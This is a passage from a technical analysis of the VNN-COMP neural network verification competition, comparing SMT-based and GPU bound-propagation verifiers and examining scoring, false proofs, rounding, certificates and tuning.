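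### Strong numerical tools left too

Tools that computed bounds also stopped entering. VeriNet, ERAN, OVAL and MN-BaB, a verifier from ETH Zurich, finished directly behind α,β-CROWN in 2021 and 2022, but none of them appears in the 2023 ranking. Marabou's absence is therefore less suspicious than it would be if only logical solvers had stopped entering.

These departures make the entry list an unreliable sample of the best available verifiers. α,β-CROWN's team was large enough to continue when its leaders and members changed, but a research group that loses one or two developers may have to stop, whatever method its tool uses.

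Newer tools of the same general kind replaced the missing numerical tools, VeriNet and MN-BaB, so bound-based search is still well represented, but no comparable solver replaced Marabou, the missing logical solver. Among the thirteen entrants of 2026, only NeuralSAT uses the DPLL(T) design of SMT solvers.

One other entrant, SobolBox, uses the SMT solver Z3, but not to reason about the network. It uses Z3 to read the allowed input ranges from the property file, estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and then uses Z3 again to compare that range with the property. SobolBox placed twelfth, which is evidence about how well sampling works rather than SMT solving.

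The 2025 and 2026 rankings therefore mostly compare numerical tools with one another. They can show that α,β-CROWN's linear bounds do better than CORA's zonotopes or NNV's star sets, which are another way of enclosing possible outputs. They are much weaker evidence of how any of these tools would compare with a logical solver that had received as much work.

Some researchers have also changed methods. Elena Botoeva of the University of Kent worked on NeVer2, which combined bound propagation with star sets, branched on uncertain ReLUs, and came sixth in 2024. In 2026 she was on the team for Bright, which runs branch-and-bound in batches on a GPU, using techniques that the α,β-CROWN team had published. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook supervised nnenum, a star-set tool, for several years before entering Vibecheck, which has its own GPU search.

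Choices like these are evidence that experienced developers think GPU search is the better approach. But the competition also influences these choices, since a developer who sees the same tool win every year, and can read its papers and code, has a good reason to build something similar. The growing number of GPU entrants therefore partly reflects earlier rankings and should not count as separate confirmation of them.

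### NeuralSAT, a logical search on a GPU

NeuralSAT is difficult to place in either family, because it combines the clause learning of SMT solvers with bounds computed on a GPU.

A slightly larger version of the small network shows what clause learning can add:

```
x₁ and x₂ lie between −2 and 2
a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)     b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)     r = max(0, x₁)
y = −a − b − 0.1r
property: y > −5
```

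Suppose the solver first makes r active and then a active. An active a forces b to be 0, so y is at least −4 − 0.2 = −4.2 and no counterexample exists in this branch. The same is true if r is inactive, because r can lower y by at most 0.2 in either case. The solver can therefore learn the rule "a is not active in any counterexample" and apply it everywhere.

The solver then tries the case where a is inactive. Now b is at most 4 and y is again at least −4.2, whether r is active or inactive. Both cases for a have failed, so the property holds, and the solver does not need to examine the branches in which r is inactive. A search that split on r first and did not record why each branch failed would have to bound four subproblems instead of two.

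In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team added a closely related method called BICCOS, which derives new constraints, or cuts, from subproblems that the verifier has already ruled out. For example, if no counterexample can have both ReLU 1 and ReLU 3 active, a logical solver stores the clause "not both". A numerical tool can store the same fact as s₁ + s₃ ≤ 1, where each s is 1 if its ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. Clause learning and cuts are different techniques, but both prevent the search from repeating work.

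NeuralSAT's results have varied more than those of any other regular entrant.

| Edition | NeuralSAT's place | Tools ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 7 |
| 2024 | 8 | 8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 7 |
| 2026 | 4 | 13 |

The developers describe the same DPLL(T) design in 2023, 2025 and 2026, so the design can't explain these swings. The code, the range of benchmarks or the penalties must explain at least part of them. The 2023 competition version, for instance, lacked the parallel search that the developers added later.

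NeuralSAT earned 89% of the possible points in 2025, but it must have earned no more than a third in 2024, or 400 of 1,200. That year it finished two places below NeVer2, whose developers listed only four benchmarks, worth at most 400 points in total.

NeuralSAT finished fourth in 2026, although it proved the third-highest number of properties. It proved 1,639, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN and 1,586 for PyRAT. Penalties, which probably came from rejected counterexamples, moved it from third place to fourth. Its developers also say they do not tune it for individual benchmarks.

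How we classify NeuralSAT changes what the rankings appear to show. If we count it as a logical solver because of its search, then a logical solver came second in 2025 with 91% of the winner's score, and a logical design is compatible with using a GPU. If we count it as a numerical tool because of its bounds and its use of a GPU, then no strong logical solver took part in 2025 or 2026, and the results from those years cannot show that logical solvers lost.

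The results don't show which part of NeuralSAT accounts for its performance, because VNN-COMP scores whole programs and nobody entered a version without clause learning or one with an exact theory solver. NeuralSAT is also hard to compare with Marabou. Marabou finished higher in 2023 and 2024, the two years they both competed, and NeuralSAT got its best result in the first year that Marabou was absent.

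### Vibecheck and Bright

Two tools that first entered in 2026 help separate the effect of a verifier's method on its score from the effect of the work put into it. Vibecheck and Bright both compute linear bounds and run branch-and-bound on a GPU. Vibecheck earned 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN, while Bright earned 1,000.5 points, or 43% as many.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the тool "vibe-coded", which usually means that a developer tells an AI model what to build and leaves most of the code to it. Bak described the work in "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding", published in July 2026. Vibecheck adjusts the slopes of its ReLU bounds as α-CROWN does. It also uses zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer optimisation and a GPU search that its developers describe as "maybe new".

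Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva designed Bright as a research tool in which other researchers can easily swap one branching rule for another. They describe it as still under development.

Vibecheck finished 1,278.1 points ahead of Bright, mainly because it can handle more of the networks rather than because it searches better. At least 1,178.6 points of that gap, or 92%, came from the 13 benchmarks on which Bright had no score. On the 11 benchmarks where Bright did score, it fell only 99.5 points short of the maximum, so Vibecheck could have gained at most 99.5 points there.

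In 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, finished 618.5 points ahead of NeuralSAT, the only entrant with a DPLL(T) design. It finished 1,343.5 points ahead of Bright, which is a GPU linear-bound tool like α,β-CROWN. A tool's method was therefore a poor guide to its place that year.

Vibecheck also provides some evidence for the method. It has its own search, yet it came close to α,β-CROWN in the regular track, where it proved 1,947 properties, 98% as many as α,β-CROWN. In the extended track it earned 574.0 of the 600 possible points. Before 2026, α,β-CROWN's lead could have come from years of tuning by one large team, but a second program's strong results are hard to explain unless the techniques themselves work well on these benchmarks.

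A newcomer would probably need longer than the two months that Vibecheck took. Bak has helped write the competition's reports since 2021 and has entered nnenum in several editions, so he already knew the benchmarks and the common failures of verifiers.

Vibecheck still weakens one possible defence of logical solvers, that only a large team can cover so many benchmarks. An SMT-style solver built in the same way would test the logical design better than any entry so far, but nobody has entered one yet.

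## Does a winning score mean sound proofs?

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for an unsat answer, which claims that no counterexample exists, without checking the proof behind it. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple way to check an unsat answer. A high score therefore means that a tool gave many answers that no other tool disproved. This is good evidence of sound proofs on some benchmarks but very little on others.

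### How wrong answers come to light

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance in advance. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that answered sat. The tools that answered unsat are penalised if its counterexample is valid; otherwise, the tool that submitted it is penalised. The organisers ignore any output value in the submitted file and compute the output themselves. In 2023, Brix and colleagues published a second ranking in which wrong or missing output values counted against a tool.

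Entrants submit no evidence with an unsat answer, so a false proof loses points only if another entrant finds a valid counterexample. In the 2026 regular track, entrants found counterexamples for about 1,183 of the 3,373 instances. On the other 2,190 or so (65%), no entrant could lose points for answering unsat.

A program that always printed "unsat" without opening the network would have scored 100 on each of nn4sys, vggnet16, vit and yolo, where nobody found a counterexample. It would also have scored 73.3 on linearizenn and 4.0 on metaroom, for a total of about 477, more than SobolBox's 450.8.

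Adding an attack would raise the program's score a lot. SuperSimple, the minimal verifier, found as many counterexamples as any other tool on ten of the benchmarks, including two where no tool found any. It returned "unknown" when its bounds were too loose. If it had returned "unsat" instead, it would have scored 100 on each of those ten benchmarks and risen from ninth place to fifth.

Nothing suggests that any entrant did this deliberately, but a programming error that turns a failed proof into an unsat answer can have the same effect.

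### ACT's 200 proofs on vit

In the 2026 results, this matters most for the vision-transformer benchmark, vit. ACT answered unsat on all 200 instances, and no tool recorded a counterexample. The proposers had already removed the instances that a strong gradient attack could break.

| Tool | Unsat answers on vit, 2026 | Score | Score if ACT had not entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 100.0 | – |
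| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5 | 90.2 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0 | 56.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5 | 51.2 |
| n2v | 20 | 10.0 | 16.3 |

Five counterexamples would have reversed this result. ACT would have lost 10 points for each answer and another 150 for each penalty, leaving it with 1,200 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,230. Thirteen would have reduced its score to 0.

ACT's answers may all be right. The proposers' attack found no counterexamples on any of these instances, so many of the 77 properties that α,β-CROWN couldn't prove may well hold. ACT's developers also describe a safeguard that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the computed bounds. This check can reveal a bug but can't rule bugs out. In the small two-input network, for example, if a verifier wrongly calculated that b never exceeds 3, the input x₁ = x₂ = −2 would expose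 the error, because it gives b = 4.

ACT's results on other benchmarks are a reason for caution. On cifar100, the other large image-classifier benchmark it entered successfully, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. It also received seven penalties on dist_shift. Eight instances in that benchmark have known counterexamples, and ACT found a counterexample for one of them. Its 64 accepted proofs cover every instance outside those eight, so the penalties must have been for the other seven. They could be for false proofs or invalid counterexamples, which look the same in the results.

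The same benchmark also has a precedent from 2023, when Marabou reported proofs for every vit instance and no entrant could produce a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that Marabou's answers were unsound. Brix and colleagues trace the error to Marabou's use of Gurobi, which could return "infeasible" (no counterexample) where counterexamples should exist.

That error affects the best result a logical solver has achieved in the competition, Marabou's second place in 2023. Up to 100 of Marabou's points, out of a possible 1,000, were for answers that its developers no longer defended. Marabou's failure shows that a perfect score on vit needs independent confirmation, though it doesn't show that ACT, a different program, was wrong in 2026.

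### Answers based on samples

SobolBox returns unsat if the output range it estimates by sampling and optimisation contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

Random sampling can miss violations even in the small network. Its output is y = −|x₁ + x₂|, and the property y > −3.9 fails only in two corners of the input square, which make up 0.0625% of its area. A thousand random samples would miss both corners more than half the time. SobolBox's optimisation would easily find them here, but it is not guaranteed to find violations in a network with many inputs and a less regular output.

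The organisers accepted 204 unsat answers from SobolBox in 2026, which earned it about 224 of its 450.8 points. On cgan, a benchmark of image generators, they credited it with nine proofs, compared with eight each for α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. SobolBox earned points for at least one property that neither leading tool proved. It also received two penalties on cgan, probably for answering unsat where other tools found counterexamples, and these reduced its cgan score to 0.

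NNV's one GPU-based method uses conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. From a sample of inputs, it estimates a range that will contain the outputs of most new inputs drawn in the same way. NNV's developers say it scales better to large networks. For the small network, a guarantee that at least 99.9% of inputs satisfy y > −3.9 would be true, but the property would still be false because it must hold for every input. The same team's newer tool, n2v, also offers a conformal method.

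This may explain NNV's 190 reported proofs on cifar100 in 2025, though the totals don't show which of its methods produced them. The proposers kept counterexamples in about 18% of the instances, or around 36 of 200. If the 2025 set had the same share, at most 164 properties were true and at least 26 of NNV's answers were wrong. The official scoring still counted all 190.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

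A benchmark with known answers can expose false proofs without relying on other entrants. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses networks trained to have counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. Several of the researchers have worked on α,β-CROWN, including its faculty co-leader, Huan Zhang.

For each network, they chose 20 random points and randomly assigned each to one of two classes. They planted a counterexample near each of ten of these points, close to a corner of the allowed region. They then trained the network to misclassify the planted inputs while correctly classifying the inputs found by a gradient attack.

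These goals conflict, so the team made two adjustments. It trained the network to score the wrong class higher by a margin of only 0.01, because larger margins made the planted inputs easier to find. It also trained on attack inputs from the last 300 rounds, since correcting only the newest ones often undid earlier corrections.

After training, the team attacked each network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and a standard collection of other attacks. Across 26 small networks, it kept only the 206 of 260 planted counterexamples that the attacks did not find. In the two networks where the team measured it, the average distance from a planted input to a correctly classified one was less than 0.001.

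Zhou and colleagues then tested four verifiers with a 100-second limit. Any unsat answer on one of the 206 instances had to be wrong.

| Verifier | False proofs | Instances it could read |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |
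| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library that both tools use. Some of the test networks contained average-pooling layers, which slide a small window across the input and average the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the bounds were wrong, and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since corrected the error.

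Marabou's false proofs involved two vision transformers and a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspected its connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver but hadn't found the exact cause. Both the GPU tools and the logical solver therefore failed because of ordinary software faults, not because branch-and-bound or constraint solving is unsound in theory.

The tests found no errors in PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The verifiers gave no answer on most of the instances, so the tests had little chance to reveal further bugs. Matching unsat answers from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple also shouldn't be treated as independent, because the three share a library and a faulty bound in it could make them all wrong.

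VNN-COMP 2026 used a version called soundnessbench, with two networks and 60 instances. Five verifiers each proved 14 properties, so the other 46 instances probably all contain counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT seven, while CORA and SuperSimple found none. The counterexamples were evidently no longer hard for the strongest tools to find.

The one error that reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 83.0 was probably on the instance whose counterexample it hadn't found, but the error could have been either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues write that they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future. Until the competition does this, a false proof goes unpenalized, even on soundnessbench, if no entrant finds the counterexample.

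### When a counterexample depends on the machine

A valid counterexample can also be hard to define, because computers store only a limited number of digits and round after every step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds to 1.00 after each step and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.00 + 0.008, which it rounds to 1.01. If the property is that the output never exceeds 1.00, the same input is a counterexample only when the machine adds the small numbers first.

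Real machines keep many more digits, but a GPU and a CPU may still add thousands of products in different orders. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to the competition's mailing list, Wu (2025) described inputs that were valid counterexamples on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the 2025 results both with and without a tolerance.

The tolerance changed the ranking only in fifth and sixth place, where NNV and nnenum switched, according to Kaulen and colleagues. NNV lost all its points on cifar100, which helps explain the switch.

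Neither scoring rule is fully satisfactory. With no tolerance, a false proof can go unpenalized because the counterexample to it is rejected over a rounding error. With a tolerance on the inputs, a tool can lose points for a correct proof. In the small network, the property y > −4.00005 is true, because y never falls below −4. But if a tolerance lets both inputs reach 2.0001, y can fall to −4.0002 and the property appears false.

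The 2026 rules allow a small error in the output but none in the input. The organisers run the network with fixed software versions on the CPU of the machine chosen for the tool.

| Submitted input | Output in the organisers' run | Points for the sat answer | Effect on tools that answered unsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Penalty |
| Inside the region | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | None |
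| Inside the region | Misses by more | Penalty | None |
| Outside the region | Any | Penalty | None |

In the small network, a tool that submitted x₁ = x₂ = 2 as a counterexample to y > −4.00005 would earn full points, even though the output is −4, which satisfies the property by 0.00005. A tool that proved the property would also earn full points, although the two answers contradict each other.

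This seems to have happened in the 2026 extended track, on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 total 51, the organisers must have accepted opposite answers on at least one instance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds its results, so it makes borderline decisions repeatable but doesn't establish which answer is mathematically right.

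### Did speed come at the cost of soundness?

Rounding can also make a proof unsound. Suppose a verifier must show that an output stays above zero and computes a lower bound of 0.0000001 after thousands of rounded operations. The exact bound could be slightly below zero. A verifier can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but that takes extra work.

PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, meaning its bounds remain valid despite rounding, but in 2023 and 2026 they limited this claim to the CPU. According to the hardware tables, PyRAT moved to a machine with a GPU in 2026, so the claim doesn't cover any proofs it computed on the GPU that year.

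The α,β-CROWN team lists both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic for its tool and doesn't claim floating-point soundness in its competition entry. If protection against rounding errors made the tool four times slower, in line with the extra operations that ERAN needed, it would complete about two fewer levels of splitting on a hard instance. It would lose few points, if any, on ACAS Xu, where it often needs about two of the 116 seconds available.

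The competition gives developers no reason to accept this slowdown, because a protected proof earns the same 10 points as an unprotected one. This scoring favours fast tools, whether or not they use a GPU. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic without a guarantee, and the 2023 version of Marabou made more false proofs on SoundnessBench than any other verifier that Zhou and colleagues tested. The 2024 version made none, and on the networks with one convolutional layer it proved 45% of the ordinary instances, the same share as α,β-CROWN when it split activations. These results don't support the idea that α,β-CROWN beat logical solvers by being less careful.

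The penalties in the 2026 regular track don't support it either. α,β-CROWN had one, while Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had none. Vibecheck's clean record is notable because an AI coding agent wrote most of the tool, but a false proof can be penalized only if somebody found a counterexample for that instance.

Agreement between tools that use different methods is better evidence of soundness. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and nnenum each proved 139 properties, with methods that included linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets. On tinyimagenet, a benchmark of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also proved 139 each, but the next best tool proved 104. The proofs that put these two ahead are therefore the ones the fewest other tools can confirm.

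### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can remove much of this doubt by producing a certificate with each unsat answer. For the property y > −5 on the small network, a certificate can consist of four statements and the instruction to add them up:

```
a − p/2      ≤   2     the line above the first ReLU
b − q/2      ≤   2     the line above the second ReLU
(p + q)/2    =   0     because q = −p
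−a − b       ≤  −5     what a counterexample would require
------------------
0            ≤  −1     the sum, which is impossible
```

A separate program can check the four statements and their sum using exact fractions, without relying on the solver's search, arithmetic or libraries. If the solver split the problem, the certificate must contain a contradiction for every subproblem and show that the subproblems cover all cases.

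Marabou can produce certificates of this general kind, but they don't cover everything it does. On the vit benchmark in 2023, it relied on Gurobi's verdict, which came with nothing a checker could test. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a certificate system built for one verifier can't be used to test most others.

Verifiers that use GPU search could, in principle, also produce certificates. A linear-bound verifier could save the slopes α and multipliers β for each subproblem it discards, and a checker could recompute the bounds exactly. With thousands of subproblems, the certificate could be very large and take a long time to check. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on proof generation by NeuralSAT's developers, so this research extends beyond solvers based on simplex.

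Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs for unsat answers "a longer term goal" and give no date. If they also reject answers without a proof, every entrant will have to put some of its effort into producing proofs, and a checker could confirm or refute ACT's result on vit. Marabou's developers already have many of the tools needed for this, but there is no mention of any in α,β-CROWN's competition entry.

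## Do evaluations outside the competition agree?

In tests outside VNN-COMP, GPU verifiers also did better than CPU verifiers on most image classifiers, even when the tools used their default settings and the GPU verifiers had much less time. The tests are weaker evidence that one tool is best everywhere, because some instances were solved only by a tool that ranked well below the leader. On one type of network, that tool was often Marabou.

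### Eight verifiers with their default settings

The broadest of these tests, by König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, covered eight complete verifiers in versions from about 2022. None of the four researchers had developed any of the tools, and they left every setting at its default, as an engineer trying a new program probably would.

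They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and 38 on CIFAR-10's small photographs. They tested each network on 100 images, checking whether the class stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 0.012. They later repeated the test with eight other limits between 0.004 and 0.04. The work took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

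Each verifier had an hour per query. CPU verifiers ran on one processor core with 3 GB of memory, and GPU verifiers ran on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti. König and colleagues first ranked the two groups separately, because GPUs cost more to run and because a CPU machine can work on many queries at once, one per core. VNN-COMP gives a verifier the whole machine for every instance, so it doesn't measure the advantage of running queries in parallel.

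On ReLU networks, VeriNet solved the most MNIST queries among the CPU tools, and Neurify, an older verifier based on interval bounds, solved the most CIFAR-10 queries. Among the GPU tools, β-CROWN (the core of α,β-CROWN) led on MNIST, and BaDNB (part of the OVAL verifier) led on CIFAR-10.

König and colleagues then compared all eight tools at equal cost. A cloud machine similar to their GPU machine cost $2.176 an hour, 46.9 times as much as one similar to their CPU allocation, which cost $0.0464. They therefore cut the GPU tools' time from an hour to about 77 seconds. The table shows the results for 2,500 queries on each set of images.

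| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST solved | MNIST proofs | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,245 | 2,143 | 1,819 | 61 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,083 | 2,025 | 1,622 | 16 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,171 | 1,072 | 2,217 | 86 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 1,675 | 841 | 20 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 1,686 | 76 | 26 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 995 | 400 | 6 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 748 | 915 | 20 |
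| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 161 | 307 | 0 |

The shorter limit made little difference to the GPU tools. With a full hour, β-CROWN solved only two more MNIST queries, and the largest difference was for BaDNB, which solved 115 more on CIFAR-10. König and colleagues call the cost comparison illustrative because the prices are for similar machines rather than the ones they used. But β-CROWN solved 446 more MNIST queries with a 77-second limit than the best CPU tool solved with an hour, so the GPU tools' lead on MNIST is hard to attribute to a larger hardware budget.

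The comparison between Marabou and VeriNet better separates the effect of the method from that of the chip, because each had a single core. VeriNet, which computes linear bounds, solved 798 more MNIST queries than Marabou. This agrees with the 2021 competition, where VeriNet beat Marabou on the same type of CPU machine.

Part of that gap may come from the memory limit. Marabou ran out of memory on 593 of the 1,499 MNIST queries it failed to solve, and timed out on the other 906. In the competition, it ran on a machine with 256 GB of memory. When König and colleagues gave nnenum ten times as much memory, it mostly timed out instead of solving more queries, but they didn't repeat that test with Marabou.

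The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about proof methods. Every CPU tool hit technical errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 queries, mostly related to network structure. König and colleagues ran the GPU tools directly but ran the CPU tools through DNNV, which translates networks and properties into each verifier's format, and they note that some of the errors might not occur without it. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 queries that at least one GPU tool solved when given a full hour, 2,262 had counterexamples, so the totals mostly reflect differences in attacks and software support.

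Results were mixed for networks with other activation functions. On MNIST, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 queries for tanh networks and 581 of 600 for sigmoid networks, while β-CROWN solved 319 and 306 at equal cost. On CIFAR-10 tanh and sigmoid networks, β-CROWN solved hundreds of queries and VeriNet solved none. Marabou supports sigmoid activations but solved no sigmoid queries on either dataset.

The study uses default settings and a larger set of networks, which removes two of the competition's possible biases. But it still tests only image classifiers, and an exact solver might do better on control networks such as ACAS Xu. The choice of networks also isn't neutral, because 60 of the 79 came from the public collection of ERAN, a bound-propagation verifier, and researchers had used the networks to test their own methods. MIPVerify, a verifier that translates the whole network into a mixed-integer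 program, is missing because DNNV couldn't run robustness queries on it.

### What a second tool adds

A tool that solves few instances can still be worth running if it solves ones that the others can't. König and colleagues measure this with the marginal contribution, which is the number of instances that would go unsolved if one tool were removed from the group. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one tool in the group V solves, then for a tool v:

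```
marginal contribution of v = s(V) − s(V without v)
```

Suppose tool A solves instances 1 to 4, tool B solves 1 to 3, and tool C solves only 5. A and C each have a marginal contribution of 1, and B has 0. By this measure, C looks as useful as A, and B looks useless, although B would be a good substitute for A.

König and colleagues therefore also report the Shapley value, which is the number of solved instances a tool adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the tools could join. For a count of solved instances, this amounts to splitting the credit for each instance equally among the tools that solve it. A gets 2.5, B gets 1.5 and C gets 1.

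Over all nine pixel limits, Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of the eight tools on MNIST networks with ReLUs, even at equal cost. It accounted for 44% of the tools' total marginal contribution, compared with 24% for VeriNet, 14% for MN-BaB and 3% for β-CROWN. Counting only proofs, Marabou's share was 61%. At a pixel limit of 0.012 its share was 6%, so its advantage came mainly from queries with larger limits.

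These percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. Marabou solved 784 queries that no other CPU tool solved, and including the GPU tools can only reduce that number. So at most 3.5% of the 22,500 queries were solved by Marabou alone, while β-CROWN solved twice as many queries overall as Marabou.

Some proofs in the study came only from Marabou, so no other tool confirmed them. Researchers later found that Marabou had produced false proofs for vision transformers and tanh networks, but these give no particular reason to doubt its results on ReLU networks. Even if a GPU tool agreed with Marabou, that would not show the results were correct, because *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports a test in which β-CROWN wrongly classed 97% of the images as robust.

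Running two tools side by side, as a portfolio, helped only a little. VeriNet and nnenum, with half an hour each, solved 1,817 MNIST queries, 18 (1%) more than VeriNet solved alone in an hour. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 CIFAR-10 queries, 48 (5%) more than Neurify alone. A portfolio is useful to someone who needs as many answers as possible, but these gains are too small to change the conclusion about which methods work best.

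König and colleagues also analysed the competition's own 2022 results, where the gain from combining verifiers was largest. On convolutional and residual networks, β-CROWN solved 312 instances and Marabou solved 122. Marabou's total included 36 instances that no other complete verifier solved, while β-CROWN's included 15. Adding Marabou to β-CROWN would have raised the total to at least 348, an increase of 12%, but would also have meant paying for a second machine.

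That result didn't extend to the other types of network. On fully connected networks, β-CROWN solved 448 instances and Marabou solved 404, each of which at least one other verifier also solved. On the group that König and colleagues label "complex", β-CROWN solved 191 and Marabou none. In 2022, Marabou was therefore strong in only part of the competition, and that strength would barely show in a total score.

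### A SAT solver inside α,β-CROWN

Logical reasoning can also supplement GPU search within a single program. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a version of α,β-CROWN extended with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, which applies logic to true-or-false variables.

The extension tentatively fixes a ReLU in one of its two cases, then computes α-CROWN bounds in one pass to see what that implies for the other ReLUs. For example, in the small network with two ReLUs, if a is active, b must be inactive. The SAT solver stores and combines these implications, so the verifier can rule out some combinations of cases without computing their bounds again.

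The extended verifier solved more unsat instances than the standard one on all four sets of image classifiers tested, and its average time on unsat instances was shorter. The networks had 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The extra reasoning took 0.2% to 6% of the total time. It made no difference to sat instances, because α,β-CROWN's gradient attack solved them all before the search began.

The researchers were testing their own method, so this isn't an independent comparison. They also gave each benchmark 96 CPU cores and an A100 GPU, far more than a VNN-COMP entrant gets. But the test keeps the bounds and the branch-and-bound search and adds only the logical part, so it isolates that part's effect, which a ranking of whole programs cannot do. It suggests that the clause learning of SMT solvers can still help on large image networks when added to GPU search.

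### How much of the lead comes from tuning?

Teams in VNN-COMP can tune their tools to each benchmark's networks but not to the exact instances. Kaulen and colleagues write that in 2025, teams fixed their settings before the organisers published the final instances.

Teams use this freedom to different degrees. In 2025 the NNV and PyRAT teams each chose different methods for different benchmarks. NeuralSAT's developers say it "works out of the box" and that they ran it without tuning. α,β-CROWN could therefore owe some of its lead over NeuralSAT to the time its team spent on settings. The scores can't show how much, because the organisers didn't also run α,β-CROWN with one fixed configuration.

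In the tests with default settings, β-CROWN beat every CPU tool on the MNIST networks, so tuning can't fully explain GPU search's lead. In the 2022 competition, β-CROWN also solved nearly everything that the other GPU entrants solved, but with default settings it fell well behind BaDNB, another GPU tool, on CIFAR-10.

BaDNB didn't enter in 2022, so the two results don't conflict directly. König and colleagues think their larger and more varied set of networks most likely explains why the GPU tools looked more evenly matched in their study. Technical errors also mattered, since they caused most of β-CROWN's failures on CIFAR-10. A team preparing for a competition would probably find and fix such errors on the networks it knew were coming, and this can matter as much as the choice of settings.

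Tuning could also help the exact methods that have fallen behind. König, van Rijn and Hoos (2022) automatically searched for good settings for the mixed-integer solvers inside two verifiers, then combined several configurations into a portfolio. This cut average CPU time by factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, concludes that such verifiers are sensitive to their settings. Comparisons using only default settings may therefore underrate them, and possibly Marabou, which uses a mixed-integer solver for part of its work.

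*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) applies automatic configuration to CROWN-style bounds. This technique usually starts by running a program with a few different settings. A statistical model then predicts which untried settings look promising, and the results of trying those improve the model. Here, the settings determine where a verifier draws its bounding lines on a curved activation such as the sigmoid. CROWN normally finds these points by binary search. Choosing them with automatic configuration improved the lower bound on the output by 25% on average, although a better bound doesn't always lead to a proof.

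Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos later applied automatic configuration to the winner too, searching for good settings for the whole verifier in *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026). If both exact solvers and GPU tools can gain from better settings, a fair comparison should give both the same amount of tuning.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared ways of training networks so that verifiers can prove more about them. Every method got 300 trials of automatic tuning on each benchmark. CROWN-IBP, an older method, gained almost 6% in ordinary accuracy over its best published result, and for larger pixel changes the older methods were about as good as the newer ones. Much of the newer methods' apparent progress had come from poor tuning of the older ones.

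The same could be true of verifiers, but a study of training can't establish that. A comparison of verifiers could copy the study's design, but tuning on the test data can inflate results. The study's results were always worse when the researchers tuned on separate images instead, so a comparison of tuned verifiers would need new networks as well as new instances.

### What happens after a thousand seconds

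Developers have tested linear-bound verifiers most often on the robustness of image classifiers. Even on this task, α,β-CROWN leaves some queries undecided after running far longer than most competition benchmarks allow.

Kaulen chose the instances for his 2026 competition benchmark from runs in which α,β-CROWN reached the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries (5%). Almost half of these timeouts (1,433) were on one of the six networks, where the verifier timed out on 14.33% of queries. On the other five, it timed out on an average of 3.1%.

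A 5% failure rate is low, but Kaulen had trained these networks to be easier to verify. Such training computes bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs and adjusts the network until those bounds are good enough, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. Without this training, the share of timeouts would probably be higher.

The timeouts also make it harder for an engineer to judge whether the worst of the six networks is safe enough to use. Its proven robustness would be 14.33 percentage points higher if every undecided query turned out to be robust than if none did.

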